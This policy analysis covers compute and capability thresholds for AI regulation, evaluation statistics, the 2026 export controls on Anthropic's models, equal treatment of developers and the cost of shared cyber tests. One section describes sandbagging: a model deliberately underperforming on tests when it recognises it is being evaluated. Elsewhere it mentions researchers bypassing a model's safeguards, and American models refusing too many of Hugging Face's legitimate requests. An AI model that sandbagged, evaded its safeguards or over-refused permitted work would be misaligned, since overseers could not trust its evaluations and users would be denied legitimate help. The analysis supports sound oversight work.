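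Outsiders who lack the training details can only roughly estimate a model's training compute. When Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. A regulator therefore needs records from developers or cloud providers to settle cases near a threshold.

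### What training compute misses

Compute is only an indirect measure of risk. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring more risk. Because none of these relationships is exact, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

A compute threshold becomes a cruder measure of capability as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train today and training efficiency doubles every year. In two years it will take 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. Some researchers would correct for this with "effective compute", which multiplies the compute used in training by the efficiency of the developer's methods relative to an agreed baseline. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with methods four times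 as efficient as the baseline would count as 1.2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using this measure for now, because researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it and checking a figure could require access to a company's trade secrets.

Distilling a smaller model from a stronger one causes a larger and more sudden gap between compute and capability. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The EU's rules suggest adding the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If a 400-billion-parameter model wrote all 5 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that would add 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 4.9 × 10^24 would still be less than half the EU threshold, although the small model might have inherited much of the large one's ability.

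Training compute also doesn't count the computing a model uses to answer. A 400-billion-parameter model performs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it reasons through 100,000 tokens first, it performs about a hundred times as many operations and may solve much harder problems, but its training compute is unchanged. Two companies could offer the same model with very different abilities, depending on how much computing they let each user buy.

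The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's compute threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Compute thresholds can also cover models that pose little catastrophic risk. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes Sora and Veo, video generators that are unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. The laws' requirement that a model be general-purpose may exclude the video generators, but it would not exclude a large, harmless language model.

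Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, add that a compute threshold may steer developers towards efficient designs for legal rather than technical reasons. They also worry that some developers will stop training at the threshold and release models that make more errors than necessary. Heim and Koessler consider a compute threshold hard to evade, because using less compute usually makes a model less capable. Both can be right, because a large cut, such as from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP, would greatly reduce a model's capability, but a small cut to a run just above the threshold would not.

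### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might have been. The newest models on its list date from about mid-2025, so the total is higher now. Only two of the 33 have a numerical estimate above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is speculative.

The number of models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP was already likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such notable models by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its central projection for 2030 was 235, with a range of 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

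These are counts of models, and one company may train several. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions once, so a regulator that counted each version separately would have more to review. Even so, both thresholds will soon cover much more than frontier models. Leading models now use around 10^27 FLOP, ten times the American threshold, according to figures Sacks cited in EconoTimes. Unless legislators raise the thresholds, revenue tests will increasingly determine which developers avoid the heavier American duties.

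### How to build a capability threshold

A capability threshold starts with a threat scenario, a description of who might use the model, for what purpose and with what result. For example, a small criminal group with ordinary computer skills might use a model to break into a hospital's network. The test must resemble that scenario. Evaluators could give the model 100 practice break-ins on simulated networks and compare its success with what the group could achieve using existing tools. Without that comparison, a high score might only mean the tasks were easy.

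The test also needs an elicitation standard, which sets how hard evaluators must try to bring out the model's abilities. It should specify the prompts, software tools, number of attempts and computing budget, and whether evaluators must first undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. These choices can greatly change the result. According to research that Heim and Koessler cite, improvements made after the main training run can raise capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If one developer's evaluators get a score of 30% with simple prompts and another's get 55% from an equally capable model with better tools, a 50% threshold would treat the two developers differently.

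The pass mark, the score at which duties begin, depends on how much harm a given success rate would make possible and how much risk the public will accept, so statistics cannot determine it. A model that succeeds in half its attempts may be nearly as dangerous as one that always succeeds if an attacker can try again, but much less dangerous if the first failure raises an alarm.

For several of the risks that legislators care about, there is not yet an agreed test or threshold. Khan, in the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, says this is true even of cyber and biological capability, and that loss of control and AI's ability to improve itself are even harder to measure. OpenAI proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop the methods with the companies it would evaluate. Those companies have much of the expertise, but they would also gain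 influence over when the duties apply to their rivals.

### Allowing for error

Any test uses a limited number of tasks, so a score is only an estimate of the model's true success rate. If the tasks are independent, the usual 95% interval is:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks)

For a score of 50% on 100 tasks, the square root is 0.05 and the interval is about ±10 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks are ten close variations on each of ten problems, and the model always solves either all ten variations of a problem or none, the test has only ten independent results and the interval grows to ±31 points.

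If the pass mark is 50%, a model with a true success rate of 45% has about an 18% chance of reaching it by luck, which would bring its developer under the duties. A model with a true rate of 55% has about a 13% chance of missing it. If the second model's developer could run the test five times on fresh tasks and report only the lowest score, the chance of missing the mark would rise to about 51%. The rules therefore need to fix the number of runs in advance and require developers to report all of them.

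A cautious regulator can allow for error by starting the duties at a score of 40% instead of 50%. Few models with a true rate above 50% would then escape, but more harmless models would be covered. With 400 tasks, the regulator could raise the trigger to about 45% with the same caution. If each task cost $500 in computing and staff time, the larger test would cost $200,000 instead of $50,000. A small firm whose model scored 42% would benefit from the higher trigger, provided it didn't have to pay the extra $150,000 itself.

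This margin accounts only for chance in the selection of tasks. It does not account for testers failing to draw out a model's full abilities, or for better tools that users may invent after release. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators include a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for such improvements when they set a compute threshold. Test scores have no standard equivalent, which is another reason to repeat tests during a model's life.

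### Deliberate underperformance

A developer might try to avoid the duties by training a model to do badly on known tests, or by selecting tests that the model happens to fail. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge, if it recognised that it was being tested and a low score served its goals. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging".

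Evaluators can make it harder to hide a model's abilities by choosing the tasks themselves, keeping some of them secret, and comparing results across tests that require similar skills. They can also briefly train the model on related tasks to see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that it already had the ability. Evaluators can check scores against training compute too, since a model trained with 10^27 FLOP that scores worse than one trained with 10^25 needs an explanation. None of these methods can prove that an ability is absent, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, especially when the developer ran the test alone.

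### Compute as a filter, tests as the trigger

Heim and Koessler would combine the two measures in stages. A developer whose model crossed a compute threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results would determine which safeguards the model needed. Compute could also trigger a few precautions, such as protecting the model from theft during training, but the developer could drop them if tests later showed they were unnecessary.

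Heim and Koessler's underlying principle is that cruder triggers should lead to duties that are cheaper and easier to reverse. Compute is good enough for deciding who must run a test, but not for deciding who must withdraw a product. By this standard, ControlAI's training licence attaches one of the strictest duties to the crudest measure. Heim and Koessler allow an exception when a threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies.

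A compute threshold that limits which models must be tested matters most to small developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be a "death knell" for many start-ups, and would mostly examine models that foreseeably pose no risk. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as above 10^25. If a full set of tests cost $500,000 per model, testing the larger group would cost $162 million and the smaller one about $17 million.

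Staging also weakens Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that a capability trigger discourages developers from looking for dangerous behaviour, because every developer above the compute threshold has to look.

But a compute threshold alone misses dangerous models trained with less compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts how a May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, which was later vetoed, tried to close this gap. The draft covered any model that was either trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained above that line in 2024. The second test guarded against missing efficient models. The final version dropped that test and, to avoid covering models that were cheap to train, required a training cost above $100 million as well as the compute.

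Transformer describes a clause about similar performance as "a bit of a fudge" that may be necessary. A cheap screening test would make the clause less vague. Developers somewhat below the compute threshold could run a short public benchmark, and only those with high scores would go on to the full tests. Public benchmarks are easy to game, so a regulator would also need the power to order a full test when it had other reasons for concern.

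### The EU's presumption and rebuttal

The EU AI Act already comes close to a two-stage design. It places its heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay and within two weeks, but may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the heavier duties do not apply.

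The Commission may also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The EU can therefore regulate an efficiently trained or distilled model that would fall outside all three American laws. Those laws also have no rebuttal process, so a developer above 10^26 FLOP has duties even if every test shows that its model is harmless.

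The 400-billion-parameter model in the example crosses the EU threshold, so its developer would have to notify the Commission. The developer could reasonably argue for an exemption, since leading models use nearly 30 times as much computing. But that alone would not be enough, because an efficient training method might have made up much of the difference. The developer would also have to pay for legal work and for tests comparing its model with the most advanced ones. Seeking the exemption is cheaper than years of unnecessary duties, but it is another fixed cost, and it leaves the developer uncertain until the Commission decides.

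### Moving the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing available per dollar has doubled every 2.1 years. A fixed capability threshold also covers more developers over time. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the cyber capabilities that the leading closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. A cyber threshold that only the leading closed models reach today might therefore cover an open-weight developer by the middle of 2027.

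Regulators could have reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, though doing so would also bring in smaller firms. As chips get cheaper, more small firms can afford to train models above the threshold. Regulators could raise it if they want to spare those firms, but the models above the old threshold would be no less dangerous. They might also raise it if experience showed that models just above it were safe, or if society became better at withstanding attacks.

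A law could set the compute threshold as a fraction of the largest known training run, such as one tenth. The largest run used about 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold would now be about 10^26. If the largest run grew fourfold in a year, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26, and the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer have duties for it, even though the model was no safer. Regulators would also need the leading developers to disclose their largest runs. This approach works better for duties meant to give governments early warning of new abilities than for duties meant to control abilities already known to be dangerous.

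Officials' power to change the thresholds varies. The European Commission can change its thresholds without a new act of Parliament. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust who is covered, but legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations to the legislature. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that agencies can update definitions faster and with more expertise, but that courts can strike down an agency's definition on grounds that would not defeat a statute. A common compromise is to put a broad definition in the statute and let an agency write and revise a more detailed one.

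California has released its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards use SB 53's definitions, a developer just above the threshold could face much more than a duty to publish reports.

### Softening the cliff

Khan's comparison of audits and evaluations to a tollbooth describes a cliff, where a little growth brings a large new cost. Suppose a firm with a model above the compute line has annual revenue of $490 million. Expanding would add $30 million in revenue and $4.5 million in profit in the first year, and the extra profit would grow by 20% a year. But it would also take the firm past $500 million in revenue, where duties costing $6 million a year begin.

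The table compares three ways of introducing those duties. The first imposes them all at once. The second imposes a quarter of the cost in the first year, half in the second, three quarters in the third and the full cost from the fourth year on. The third requires $4 million of testing and security from the start and phases in only the $2 million for audits and reporting. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

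| Year | Extra profit before compliance | Net gain, all duties at once | Net gain, all duties phased | Net gain, only audits and reporting phased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | −0.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 6.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 7.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Total | 24.2 | +0.2 | +9.2 | +3.2 |

If all the duties begin at once, the firm loses money for two years and barely breaks even over four. A rich company could wait out the losses, but a firm short of cash might decide not to expand. Phasing in all the duties removes the loss but delays the tests, even though a dangerous model is just as dangerous in its first year. Requiring the tests from the start and phasing in only the audits and reports protects the public better, and the firm can still expand without a loss in any year.

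Phasing in the duties over time helps firms that keep growing. But if the firm's extra profit stayed at $4.5 million, it would lose $1.5 million a year once the full duties applied, and would still have a reason to stay small. Phasing in the duties by revenue would avoid this. If the cost rose evenly from nothing at $500 million in revenue to $6 million at $1 billion, a firm earning $520 million would pay only $240,000. This works only for duties that can be applied in part. Audits could go from every three years to every two and then to every year as a firm grows, but a partial test for biological weapons risk may be of little use.

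Grace periods should depend on how early a developer can know whether the duties apply to it. The state laws' revenue test already gives a short one, because it looks at the previous calendar year. A firm that first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large developer in January 2028. Under a compute threshold, a developer can tell while planning a training run that it will be covered, so it needs little extra time. Under a capability threshold, it may not find out until its model is finished and ready to sell. It would then be reasonable to allow some time for arranging audits and writing reports, but security duties would have to begin at once, since thieves could steal the model before its release.

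Averaging revenue over several years would prevent one unusual contract from triggering the duties. If a firm earned $300 million, $600 million and $300 million in successive years, California's single-year test would make it a large developer for one year, while a three-year average of $400 million would not. But averaging would delay coverage of the fastest-growing firms. A firm that earned $300 million, $480 million and $700 million would average $493 million and avoid the duties for another year. Averaging makes no sense for capability, because a dangerous model is no safer if the developer's previous models were harmless.

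Changing a threshold can also create a cliff if it suddenly covers a developer months into a training run. Legislators could prevent this by fixing the dates of reviews, announcing each change a year ahead, and judging every training run by the threshold in force when it began. The final version of SB 1047 included a useful fallback. If the state agency had not set a new compute threshold by 2027, the old one would have stayed in force until it did. Khan notes that American federal agencies normally have to publish proposed changes to binding rules, invite comments and give reasons. That slows updates, but it gives small developers time to plan and a chance to object before a threshold meant for their largest rivals is extended to them.

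## Whether regulators can treat comparable developers alike

Even when a law defines its threshold carefully, officials must still decide which models to examine, how long to test them and what justifies a refusal. Developers with equally capable models can therefore get different results under the same rule. American officials made such decisions in the summer of 2026, when they forced one leading developer to withdraw its newest models and asked another to delay a release, without publishing any criteria.

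### The export controls on Anthropic

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", the organisations that get to use it early. The order disclaims any mandatory licence, although some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The order also creates no right that a developer could enforce in court.

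A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

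The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that remote use of software is not an export. The executive order's disclaimer did not prevent the action, because it applies only to the voluntary review and Commerce relied on a 2018 export law.

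The government had a security reason for the controls. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding. Sources also said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the executive order. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence could use the models, but calls a licence requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented.

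Anthropic disputes most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the evidence the company had received as verbal and the bypass as narrow. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, had found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but outsiders could check it if they had the Amazon report.

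On 26 June, Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. Four days later he withdrew the controls entirely, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). DW reports he did so after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security problems.

In those 18 days, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and trained a new classifier, a system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised the government dedicated research teams and a significant allocation of computing power. A small developer could hardly have done the same. If such commitments become an informal condition of approval, they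 will favour large developers even though no rule requires them.

### OpenAI's preview and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who those partners were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given a broad launch the "green light".

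| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Three days after release | Before release |
| Form | Licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| Access during the restriction | None at first; trusted partners could use Mythos from 26 June | Trusted partners |
| Length | 18 days, until Commerce withdrew the controls | 12 days, until the reported clearance |

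The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and discussed it with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the administration had no plans to publish the document. According to sources cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. Several officials would run the reviews together, with no single agency in charge.

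Fortune (2026) reports that a White House official said the administration was consulting "many more" companies than the three that had edited the draft. But Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about the rules.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). By then the administration had added a second voluntary scheme, a four-point plan for independent audits and internal controls that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back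 data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

On 3 December the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The agreement is not binding, and no small developer has signed it. If customers see these audits as a mark of approval, developers outside the group could lose business without breaking any rule.

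### What critics infer

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, the Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described it as a system of soft compliance, because a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

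For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence before foreign nationals could use its models, so "licensing" is literally accurate in its case. Applying the term to OpenAI requires an inference, because the public record shows a request and the company's agreement, but no threat. The inference is reasonable because OpenAI had just seen Commerce force a rival's models off the market. It would be stronger if officials had punished a developer after it refused a request.

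There is less evidence that officials singled out Anthropic for political reasons. The Center for American Progress points to the company's dispute with the Defense Department, which began in February and led the department to designate it a supply chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why Commerce had acted only against Anthropic, and treated deliberate targeting as speculation. Timing could also explain the different treatment. Fable was already public when officials learned of the bypass, so they could not ask Anthropic to delay the release, as they later did with GPT-5.6.

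The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its worst examples of abuse, such as officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election, are hypothetical. Outsiders have only two cases and no published test results, so they cannot tell whether officials acted for security reasons or out of hostility to the company.

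### Limiting officials' discretion

In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August how it would treat comparable developers consistently. They asked about its criteria, its deadlines, and how a company could respond to the evidence against it or appeal. Each of these safeguards limits discretion at a different stage of a decision.

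A regulator should begin by publishing its criteria. It can keep the test questions secret and still announce what the tests measure and what result leads to a restriction. Where experts have not agreed on how to measure a capability, officials can more easily favour one company.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards), which would be a partial remedy. The scale would rate each technique by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it requires and how easily others could find it. With such a scale, the June dispute could have focused on whether the bypass gave attackers anything that GPT-5.5 did not. But if only large companies write the scale, they will decide for everyone else which flaws count as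 serious.

The regulator then has to give each model the same tests and the same testing time. Suppose a team has a 5% chance each day of finding a serious bypass in either of two equally secure models. If it tests one for 10 days and the other for 30, its chance of finding a bypass is 40% for the first and 79% for the second. A rule allowing "up to 30 days" could therefore produce very different results for similar models. The number of testers matters for the same reason. A developer that invites many outside companies to look for flaws should not do worse than one that invites none. When testers do find a bypass, the regulator should try it on comparable models before restricting only one.

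If the regulator restricts a model, it should give the developer written reasons that identify the evidence, the criterion and what would lift the restriction. A developer cannot fix a vaguely described flaw. Officials can put details that would help attackers in a confidential annex. The senators also asked how officials record changes that they request informally, since a company may agree to such a request without leaving any decision for a court or a rival to examine.

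Deadlines protect small firms most. An 18-day suspension would cost the start-up in the earlier example, which spends $10 million a month, about $6 million. In an emergency, officials may need to restrict a model before they have finished testing it. Such a restriction could lapse after, say, 14 days unless they issued a full decision. Fixed deadlines are safe only if the agency has enough staff to meet them. Officials should also handle applications in the order received, or publish their reasons for moving one ahead.

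A court can check whether officials followed these rules. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued over the June controls, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. But a lawsuit can easily take longer than 18 days, and a small developer may be unable to afford one. One option in Anthropic's June 2026 framework would help by requiring the agency to go to court to obtain a restriction. The agency could impose provisional measures when a catastrophe was imminent, but they would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

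The last safeguard limits the grounds for refusal. Anthropic suggests allowing the agency to act only if a developer has not completed the required reports or evaluations, its evaluator lacked the necessary qualifications, independence, time or access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not substitute its own view of the risk. An equal-treatment clause would require "holding all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". It would also bar officials from favouring or penalising a developer for reasons unrelated to the model's test record or dangerous capabilities.

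The June dispute shows how hard this clause would be to apply. Officials complained that Anthropic did not take their concerns seriously. A company's tone should not affect the decision, but how quickly it fixes dangerous flaws affects the risk to the public. A regulator could separate the two by setting a standard repair time and recording how long each developer takes. The clause also protects only "covered models", so its reach depends on the framework's size tests. A short, fixed list of grounds could leave the agency unable to act on an unforeseen danger, which is a reason to pair it with a brief emergency power.

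### Open-weight models

The administration's framework reportedly exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). This could help their developers by sparing them a review of up to 30 days. But Nolan reports that some of these developers fear the exemption could hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, open-source developers also had little chance to object, since the White House largely left them out of the preview.

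The exemption for open-weight models does not match the difference in risk. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so releasing one is more dangerous than releasing an equally capable closed model, unless people can already download something as capable. Officials may have had another reason for the exemption, but outsiders cannot judge that reason without the text.

Equal treatment depends on whether regulators compare models by their underlying abilities or by the risk they pose once released. Suppose a closed model succeeds in 60% of simulated break-ins without its safeguards and 5% with them. An open-weight model succeeds in 40%, and users can easily remove its safeguards. If regulators test underlying ability and set the limit at 50%, only the closed model exceeds it. If they test what an attacker could do with the released product and set the limit at 20%, only the open-weight model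 exceeds it.

The second test is closer to the harm the rules aim to prevent. To apply it fairly, regulators would assume users will remove an open model's safeguards, and consider how easily someone could steal a closed model or bypass its protections. They would then compare each model with what attackers can already obtain. Every developer would face the same test, although open developers would fail it more often when their models offered a new dangerous ability.

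Some duties would still have to differ. A closed developer can fix a flaw after release, while an open developer has to find it before publishing the weights. A regulator might therefore ask the open developer to offer its model through a monitored online service for a month first. In return, the regulator could drop duties that nobody can perform for downloaded copies, such as shutting the model down, so that an impossible condition doesn't keep the open developer out of the market.

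### Foreign models

A foreign developer may refuse to take part. The US government can stop an American company from offering a model, but it has much less power over a model that a Chinese company has already published. Regulators would then treat American developers more strictly because they can enforce the rules against them, whether or not their models are more dangerous.

The senators warn that this could drive customers to Chinese models. They report that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June suspension, but a rise in one company's share price is weak evidence that customers switched. Their other example is more direct. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests.

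Regulators can test a model with published weights without its developer's cooperation by downloading it and running the same tests they would run on an American model. For a closed foreign model, they can buy access as customers, but they cannot test it before release or inspect its developer's security. They should record these gaps as uncertainty. A developer's refusal to cooperate makes the risk harder to measure, which may justify caution, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

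If a foreign model fails the tests, officials can keep it out of government systems, and legislators could stop American cloud companies from hosting it. But people could still use copies they had already downloaded, and officials should take this into account when deciding whether to restrict an American model. The restriction may be justified, even though foreign developers do not face it, if the American model can do much more than any Chinese model that people can download.

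Foreign models can also carry different risks. The senators mention censorship, espionage and theft of intellectual property. Regulators should assess these risks separately from a model's ability to help an attacker, and apply the same standard to developers from every country. Otherwise, regulators could use "national security" to justify excluding a harmless competitor from an allied country or overlooking a dangerous ability in an American model.

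### Records that would reveal bias

Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for much of the necessary information on 18 June. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had tested all models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard, and for the results. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem. A regulator could keep such information in a public register, with an entry for every model it reviewed:

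- The dates on which the developer applied, testing began and ended, and officials decided.
- The tests they ran, the hours they spent, and the results for this model and comparable ones.
- The source of any outside complaint, and whether it competes with the developer.
- The decision, its reasons, and every condition or informal request.
- Any repair, appeal or withdrawn application.

Even a small register could reveal a pattern of unequal treatment. Suppose a regulator reviews 12 similarly capable models, six from large developers and six from small ones, and misses its deadline for six of them. If five of the late decisions concern small developers, that would be suspicious, because a split at least that unfavourable to them would occur only about 4% of the time if size had nothing to do with delay. The comparison works only if the models are similar, so the register needs test results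 as well as dates. It also needs withdrawn applications, because a small firm that gave up after months of waiting would otherwise be missing from the figures.

Because some details would help attackers, the regulator could publish dates and outcomes immediately and add technical findings once the developer had fixed the flaw. An inspector with security clearance could see the full file from the start. The inspector could also have a second team retest some models without knowing who made them or what the first team had found. This would not remove all bias, since a model's answers may reveal its developer. But if the second team disagreed with the first more often on small developers' models than on large developers' models, the inspector would have good reason to examine the original tests.

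## Who builds and pays for shared evaluations

Officials can give comparable models the same tests only if someone has built those tests and employs people who can run them. Large developers can afford to build and run their own, but most small ones cannot. How a country builds and pays for evaluations therefore affects whether equal duties keep small firms out of the market.

### Costly to build, cheap to run again

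Most of the cost of a good test comes before anyone uses it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak point.

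The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The $168 covers only use of the model, not the five months of work, the design review, the computers that host the network or the staff who study each attempt afterwards. An evaluator also needs a version of the model without its cyber safeguards, which only the developer can supply. The median covers only successful runs, and a weaker model may cost more to test because its runs continue until the evaluators stop them.

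A rough calculation shows how much developers could save by sharing such a test. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of a government technical specialist at about $350,000 a year. If ten specialists spent five months on a simulated network, it would cost about $1.46 million to build. Suppose two specialists then spent a month on each model, at a cost of $58,000, and ran the test 12 times for $2,000. The cost per model would be:

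cost per model = (cost of building the test ÷ number of models) + staff time per model + cost of the runs

A developer that built the test for its own use on one model would pay about $1.52 million. If ten developers shared it and tested one model each, they would each pay about $206,000. The staffing figures are illustrative, but they show that developers can share the $1.46 million, which is the same however many models are tested. The $60,000 for staff time and runs recurs with every model.

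That recurring work can be substantial. Evaluators have to experiment with tools and prompts, and IFP notes that they may read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether a flawed question caused it to fail. IFP's budget for a fully equipped American testing centre includes $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field.

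IFP also expects tests to last for many years before they need major updates. Zero Energy suggests that this is too optimistic for frontier cyber tests, since the first models to solve it did so the first time the institute tested them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. A test that every leading model passes cannot distinguish between those models. But because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, regulators could still use the test to check whether a smaller developer's model had reached the level of GPT-6 Astra. One reason for the leading developers to pay more is that they create most of the need for new tests, while their smaller rivals can often use old ones.

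### What exists now

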